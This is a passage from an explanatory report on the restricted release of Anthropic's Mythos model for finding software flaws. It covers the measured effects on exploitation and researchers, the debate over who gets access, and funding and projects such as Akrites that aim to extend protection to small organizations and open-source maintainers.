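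Large organizations may struggle too. In a joint report described by CyberScoop, three security groups expect attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them. But large organizations can at least hire more people. Akshay Joshi of the World Economic Forum sees a widening security gap between large and small companies (Zorz, 2026, *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model*).

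### Have the attackers moved?

Before Glasswing, attackers exploited 1.4% of the members' published flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. It fell mainly because the companies published many more flaws that attackers had not used, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. At 29 published flaws a month, 1.4% is about 0.4 exploited flaws per company, and at 65 a month, 0.5% is about 0.3.

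Still, publishing so many extra flaws did not lead attackers to exploit more of them, which is good news. Mosk also found that attackers had become about 70% less likely to be using a flaw already when it became public, which suggests that defenders were finding flaws first.

These results can't show whether attackers moved from large victims to small ones, because a flaw in Windows counts as Microsoft's whether the victim is a bank or a village clinic. If attackers had switched to the Chinese firms' products, the comparison would also overstate how much safer the Glasswing members had become.

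Mosk did find that honest researchers moved to other companies' products. Many vendors pay outside researchers who report flaws, and these researchers did not have Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the members' products reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products, which helped companies outside the programme. Criminals who find the large companies' products harder to attack have a similar reason to look elsewhere, but they don't publish what they find.

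Hackers still attack large organizations and have not simply moved on to small ones. Blakeley (2026), in *The Rich Have Cyber Bodyguards*, lists the US Air Force, the CIA and the European Commission among the targets of recent months. In Britain, 32 central government services went offline as a precaution after the discovery of critical flaws. But attacks on famous institutions make the news, while a small firm that is attacked may tell nobody. Blakeley's main complaint is that pensioners are losing money to scammers who use AI while governments and companies spend billions protecting themselves. Repairing software does little to help someone whom a scammer has persuaded to send money.

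Even a complete count of victims would not show what effect Glasswing had. Attackers' AI tools improved during the same months, and the fixes went out worldwide at once, so the programme could have affected every small organization, which leaves no comparison group.

### The arguments over restricted release

The main argument for holding Mythos back was that it gave defenders time. In June Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Starting with the makers of widely used software also makes sense, since one repair to their software can protect millions of people.

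Epoch AI's findings strengthen this argument. Mythos's clearest advantage is in exploiting flaws, which attackers need to do. Defenders can already find many flaws with public models, so withholding Mythos probably hinders them less than it hinders attackers. It still hinders them somewhat, because a model that can exploit a flaw can also prove that the flaw is real, which would be especially useful to volunteers sorting through many doubtful reports.

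The head start helps only to the extent that defenders use it to fix flaws. Large companies seem to have used theirs well, but open-source projects have fixed about one in eight reported flaws, and those same companies and everyone else rely on their code.

Critics also object to who makes the choice. Axios points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and can charge them for access. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got Mythos before most of their competitors. Mosk warns of an imbalance in software security between countries. A bank in Frankfurt had no say in these decisions and, in April, no obvious way to apply for access.

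*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, calls for urgent government action. The order of 12 June shows that governments can also act abruptly and put their own country first. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, although someone would still have to receive access last.

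### Spreading the protection

Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organizations had access to Mythos after the June expansion, at most 0.1% of that number.

The company has since tried to share the model's results without handing over the model. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code, and that it was working with security companies to build the model into their products. Users get an alert or a suggested repair but can't tell the model to develop an attack. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks.

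These steps mostly help organizations that write software or employ security staff. A small clinic usually buys its software and could not repair it even with Mythos. It needs its supplier to fix the flaw and send an update that installs automatically, preferably rolled out in stages to avoid another outage like CrowdStrike's. Anthropic also recommends measures that work before any fix arrives, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

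Volunteer maintainers mainly need more people. In August Anthropic announced another $35 million for open-source security, in the form of credits for using its models. Only $4 million of the $139 million it had promised by then was cash. That $4 million would pay about 27 engineers $150,000 each for one year, and they would be shared among hundreds of projects. The credits can help find flaws and write repairs, but a person still has to check each one. The CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects, asks companies to pay for professional help in sorting reports and to give their own experts time to work on repairs (CNCF, 2026).

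In June, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a joint project whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Lagonsin, 2026, *Linux Foundation launches Akrites to fix open source flaws*). Akrites gives open source maintainers a single channel for reports of serious flaws, which should reduce duplicates. If an important piece of software has no active maintainer, Akrites will make the repairs itself. The head of one founding company said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that maintainers had fixed fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months, so Akrites is starting with a large backlog.

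Poorer countries could get the most from limited help by protecting systems that many organizations share. B&FT's *Ghana's cyberattacks reveal when Connectivity becomes Vulnerability* (2026) points out that an attacker may not need to break into 20 banks if attacking one shared system can disrupt them all. Securing that system would protect all 20, including those that can't afford a security team. But an attacker can also overwhelm the system with traffic, so the banks would need spare capacity and a way to keep working when the system is down.
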